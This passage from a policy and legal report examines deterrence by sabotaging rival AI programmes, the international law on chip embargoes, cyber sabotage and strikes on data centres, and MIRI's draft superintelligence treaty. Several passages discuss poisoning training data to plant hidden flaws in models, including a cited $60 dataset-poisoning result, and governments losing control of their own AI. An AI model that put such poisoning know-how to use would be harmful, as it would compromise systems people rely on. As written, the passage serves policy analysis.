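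RAND researchers have since proposed making AI projects resilient to attack instead of keeping them vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking it and American progress can continue. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

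Cyberattacks and missiles would both be much less useful against a programme that could quickly recover from any attack. But a rival that feared for its survival would then have no way to stop the project, and might threaten something else. Resilience also doesn't reduce the danger that the owner will lose control of its own system, and a government worried mainly about that danger would see a programme that nobody can interrupt as the worst outcome.

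### Have governments adopted the idea?

As of 2026, no government appears to have formally adopted or rejected MAIM. Official language tends to favour competition over restraint. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. A congressional advisory commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI. Leading Chinese laboratories describe their aims in terms of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to AI Frontiers. None of this suggests that either country accepts a rival's veto over its progress.

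The closest thing to an open threat of sabotage in 2026 was the Iranian video about Stargate UAE. Iran made that threat during a war and did not tie it to what the site might compute. MIRI asks why states do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, beyond imposing export controls. States may not yet believe the first premise, or they may be acting in secret, and the lack of public threats is consistent with both.

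The silence is a problem for the fourth premise. A government cannot respect a red line it has never heard of, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 and that opinion will change as officials grasp the danger. Opinion might change, but MAIM requires it to change on both sides before either makes a serious bid for AI dominance. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would be a natural place to discuss red lines.

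An American president might also find it hard to accept limits under a Chinese threat, because opponents could call doing so giving in to blackmail. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would harden and conceal its AI projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If both countries chose this policy, each would have less warning of the other's progress and fewer mild ways to interfere.

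### Would the threat lead to inspection or hiding?

If an AI programme is monitored, a rival could threaten to attack it over a precise act, such as reconnecting chips that inspectors had separated. The rival could be fairly sure that the act had happened, and an owner that avoided it would have less reason to fear an attack. If the programme is visible but unverified, the rival can threaten to attack the building but can't easily tell an attempt to build superintelligence from a month of heavy customer use.

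The threat is weakest against a covert programme. Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden project in time and an 80 percent chance of then destroying it. The overall chance of a successful attack is 24 percent, which is too low to deter even the owner in the last row of the table above, who has valuable permitted work to protect. An attack on the hidden site alone would leave that work untouched, so the owner would lose little by trying. To deter hidden work, the rival would probably have to threaten the owner's open sites as well, including those that had kept to the rules, and this could make openness seem more dangerous.

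"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that states may accept inspection to avoid being attacked by mistake. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the red line, but under MAIM it gets those inspections by threatening to respond if the rival crosses it. The state could instead threaten unrelated assets until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI regards this as a kind of blackmail that governments have reason to resist.

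A threat could avoid this circularity if the state tied it to something it could already see, such as an undeclared data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts. Finding one would be reason enough to demand an explanation or a visit, but a poor reason to attack, because most such sites would be harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect escalating pressure to reveal a rival's intentions. If the rival keeps hardening its projects and refusing talks, they say, other states will have ample confirmation that it is hostile. Judging by Iraq, a refusal seems to be weaker evidence of hostility than they suggest.

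For now, the threat of sabotage would probably lead the largest programmes to harden their sites, as the UAE plans to do, more than hide them, because large sites are hard to conceal. Hiding becomes more attractive as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Governments that want the threat to lead to inspections therefore have a reason to agree on them early. Barnett and Scher suggest that tracking the location of all AI chips from now on would make a secret data centre much less likely. They also propose early agreements against secret projects, because without them countries might never trust one another enough to accept limits.

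## Who may lawfully interrupt an AI programme?

In peacetime, a state may refuse to sell chips to a rival, but it may not bomb the rival's data centres. States disagree about whether covert sabotage is lawful. The rules come from the UN Charter and from customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Force is lawful in three cases: the state where it takes place consents, the Security Council authorises it, or a state is defending itself against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Interference short of force can still break the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide. Many states also regard intrusions into computers on their territory as violations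 of sovereignty. A state that is the victim of an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, provided they do not involve force.

| | Chip embargo | Corrupted training run | Strike on a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force? | No | Probably not, unless it causes physical damage | Yes |
| Forbidden intervention? | Usually not | Only if it is coercive | Yes |
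| Violation of sovereignty? | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Allowed as a countermeasure? | Not needed | Only against a state that has broken an obligation | No |
| Allowed as self-defence? | Not needed | Only against an actual or imminent armed attack | Only against an actual or imminent armed attack |

### Embargoes and hidden sabotage

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion, and most sanctions are retorsion. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as forbidden intervention, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. Chip controls are therefore most open to challenge under trade agreements. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the American controls in December 2022, and the United States defended them as a matter of national security.

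In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that carefully designed US operations to corrupt the data China uses to train AI could be lawful, though they do not recommend them. They doubt that data poisoning would count as force. The usual test, which *Force by Other Means* traces to the Nicaragua case, is an operation's scale and effects. Many lawyers think Stuxnet counted as force because it broke centrifuges, but no state has said so. By the same reasoning, malware that burned out chips by disabling their cooling would be closer to force than malware that only wasted computing time.

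Governments have not agreed on when a cyber operation amounts to force. According to an opinion piece in The National (2026), more than 100 states have published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations. But a UN working group dropped a sentence on when such operations amount to force after some states objected.

Whether sabotage counts as intervention depends on what the saboteur wants. Corn and Jensen think corrupting data could be coercive if the United States did it to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected right. This creates a problem for deterrence, because sabotage that comes with a demand to accept limits is more likely to be unlawful than the same sabotage without one.

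The dispute about sovereignty matters most for a corrupted training run. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides states into three groups. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computers in another country is unlawful. Most Western states consider it unlawful only if it causes physical damage or lost functionality, or interferes with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear answer. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* argues that sovereignty is a rule, because states and courts have long treated acts such as unauthorised flights over foreign territory as violations of it.

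Under the second view, a developer whose model contains hidden flaws may be unable to show any lost functionality until the flaws appear, perhaps years later. Theft of model weights causes no such loss, since the owner's copy still works. Kurosaki therefore thinks the first view protects AI best. He points out that Britain and the United States have taken positions that leave room for their own spying, but also leave them without a clear legal complaint if someone tampers with their AI.

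Even the strictest view may not cover every attack. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. If the attacker only puts bad text on its own website, there may be no unauthorised access.

A state can rarely justify sabotaging a rival's AI programme as a countermeasure, because countermeasures must respond to an earlier unlawful act and AI research is usually lawful. An AI treaty would change this, because a member that broke its limits would be acting unlawfully. Other members could then respond with cyber operations that might otherwise be unlawful, as long as these were proportionate and did not amount to a use of force.

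### Self-defence against a threat that is not yet imminent

A state that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime would probably claim self-defence. Corn and Jensen consider China's AI development extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent armed attack. They were writing about strategic competition, and a state that feared superintelligence could argue that waiting for an attack would leave it no chance to respond. That argument is weaker if the state fears that its rival will lose control of its own system, because the rival is then not planning an attack.

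Israel made a similar argument after bombing Osirak in 1981, when it said it could not wait for Iraq to build a weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. If self-defence were stretched to cover AI research, China could also use it to justify a strike on an American laboratory, since the Americans are ahead.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target in war

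Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out two conditions for lawfully attacking a data centre. The site must make an effective contribution to military action through its present or planned use, and damaging it must give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time.

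A site that processes intelligence or runs targeting software would normally meet both conditions. A contract between the site's owner and an army does not make the site a lawful target if the army's work runs elsewhere. Nor does having once trained a military model, if the site now does only civilian work. A site training a new model for an army could be a lawful target, because planned use counts. If the site is training a general-purpose model that an army might adopt later, the link to military use would probably be too speculative. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian.

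Iranian state television said Iran had struck Amazon's sites in March 2026 "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish that role before attacking. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds that the public record does not show the strikes were lawful. Boulanin, an expert quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), thought the site was very likely purely civilian and the attack unlawful.

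Many data centres serve both armies and civilians. On the dominant view, military use of part of a building makes the whole building a target. The attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to civilian servers inside the building as part of this harm, but the United States and Israel do not. If the army has copies of its data elsewhere, the attacker gains less, so a smaller amount of civilian harm would make the attack unlawful. The Intercept (2026) quotes a legal scholar who thinks an army's use of a shared commercial cloud may itself raise legal concerns, because it makes a strike on civilian services more likely.

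### What MIRI's draft treaty would authorise

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025, would explicitly authorise attacks. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only if both agreed.

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then call a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage,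 the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

However, Article XII would let members take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council if they had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. Any developer that broke the training limits without authorisation would be assumed to have this aim. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try other approaches, such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

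A Protective Action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not aim at conquest or a change of government. The attacker would publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these rules, and the Council would review the action afterwards. But a state whose data centres had just been bombed would probably deny that the attacker had followed the rules, and the United States and China could each block any ruling against themselves.

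The draft bases this power on self-defence and accepts that a state may have to act pre-emptively. It was inspired by the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states that its drafters are not well versed in international law. The UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, so Article XII could not make an otherwise illegal strike lawful. A member's signature might count as advance consent to a strike on its territory, but a government under attack would surely withdraw that consent.

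### How the draft treats non-members

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes denying AI chips and the machines for making them to countries that stay out of the coalition, banning imports of their AI services, and restricting raw materials for their AI industry. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. The team considers it vital to recruit every country with a very large number of advanced chips, and expects most of them to join because they depend on trade with the United States or China.

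Most of these trade measures would count as retorsion, subject to existing trade agreements. Under the draft, a non-member that exceeded the training limits could also face the same sabotage and strikes as a member. But a treaty does not bind countries that have not agreed to it, so the non-member would have broken no obligation. Other states therefore could not use countermeasures against it, and a strike would need the Security Council's approval or a genuine case of self-defence.

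Members could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, along with their advanced chip-making equipment. Former members would remain subject to Protective Actions. The draft cites the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is weak support for Article XII, because the authority for those sanctions came from the Council, not from the treaty.

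### A treaty without a right to attack

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ operations but no right to attack. Member governments would have to enforce the limit, report large concentrations of chips and regularly test their ability to stop a dangerous training run. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, and later negotiate over an international agency to enforce the rules.

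This proposal fits existing law much better and gives those running a compliant programme less reason to fear an attack. But it offers no way to deal with a government that refuses to stop its own project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also leaves the choice of proportionate responses to later research.

### Would authorisation make attacks more predictable?

MIRI's draft would give a compliant programme some protection it lacks today. The owner would know the limit on training, have five days to answer an accusation and learn from a public statement what would end an attack. But the draft does not define "credible evidence", and each member would judge it for itself. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately in urgent cases, so a permitted training run could become a violation partway through.

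A simple calculation shows why it matters who decides. Suppose each government has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a compliant programme is cheating, and an 80 percent chance of recognising a real violation. Suppose the governments also judge independently and always act on their conclusions.

| Who has to be convinced | Compliant programme attacked within a year | Response to a real violation | Response if the violator is the United States or China |
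|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten members | 18% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Both the United States and China | 0.04% | 64% | 0% |
| At least 8 of 15 council members | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Article XII is closest to the first row. An owner facing an 18 percent risk each year would have good reason to doubt that compliance protected it. The second row is the rule for the draft's Executive Council. The third row comes from the earlier version, in which a 15-member council would approve inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on that council but no veto.

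Majority voting does so well partly because the calculation treats the governments' errors as independent. In practice, the governments would often rely on the same intelligence and could all be wrong together, as several were about Iraq in 2003. They might also vote with their allies regardless of the evidence. Requiring a majority before any attack would probably still reassure a compliant owner more than letting each member decide alone. But it would also delay any attack, which matters if a prohibited run takes only days.

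### When the violator has nuclear weapons and a veto

The United States and China can each veto Security Council action against themselves, and MIRI's draft would give each a second veto, on the Council it would create. If one of them broke the draft's limits, it could block an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it had cheated and any call for sanctions. The other could still act alone under Article XII, but would then be in much the same position as under MAIM, facing a nuclear power that denied doing anything wrong.

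The earlier version's majority rule would remove the veto over inspections, but the violator could still refuse to let inspectors in. A vote would also not reduce the risk of nuclear retaliation. Members would probably fall back on sanctions, or on cyber operations that stayed below the level of force. The law of treaties also allows them to suspend their own obligations after a serious breach. Suspension would require neither an attack nor a Security Council vote, but it would allow the AI race to start again.
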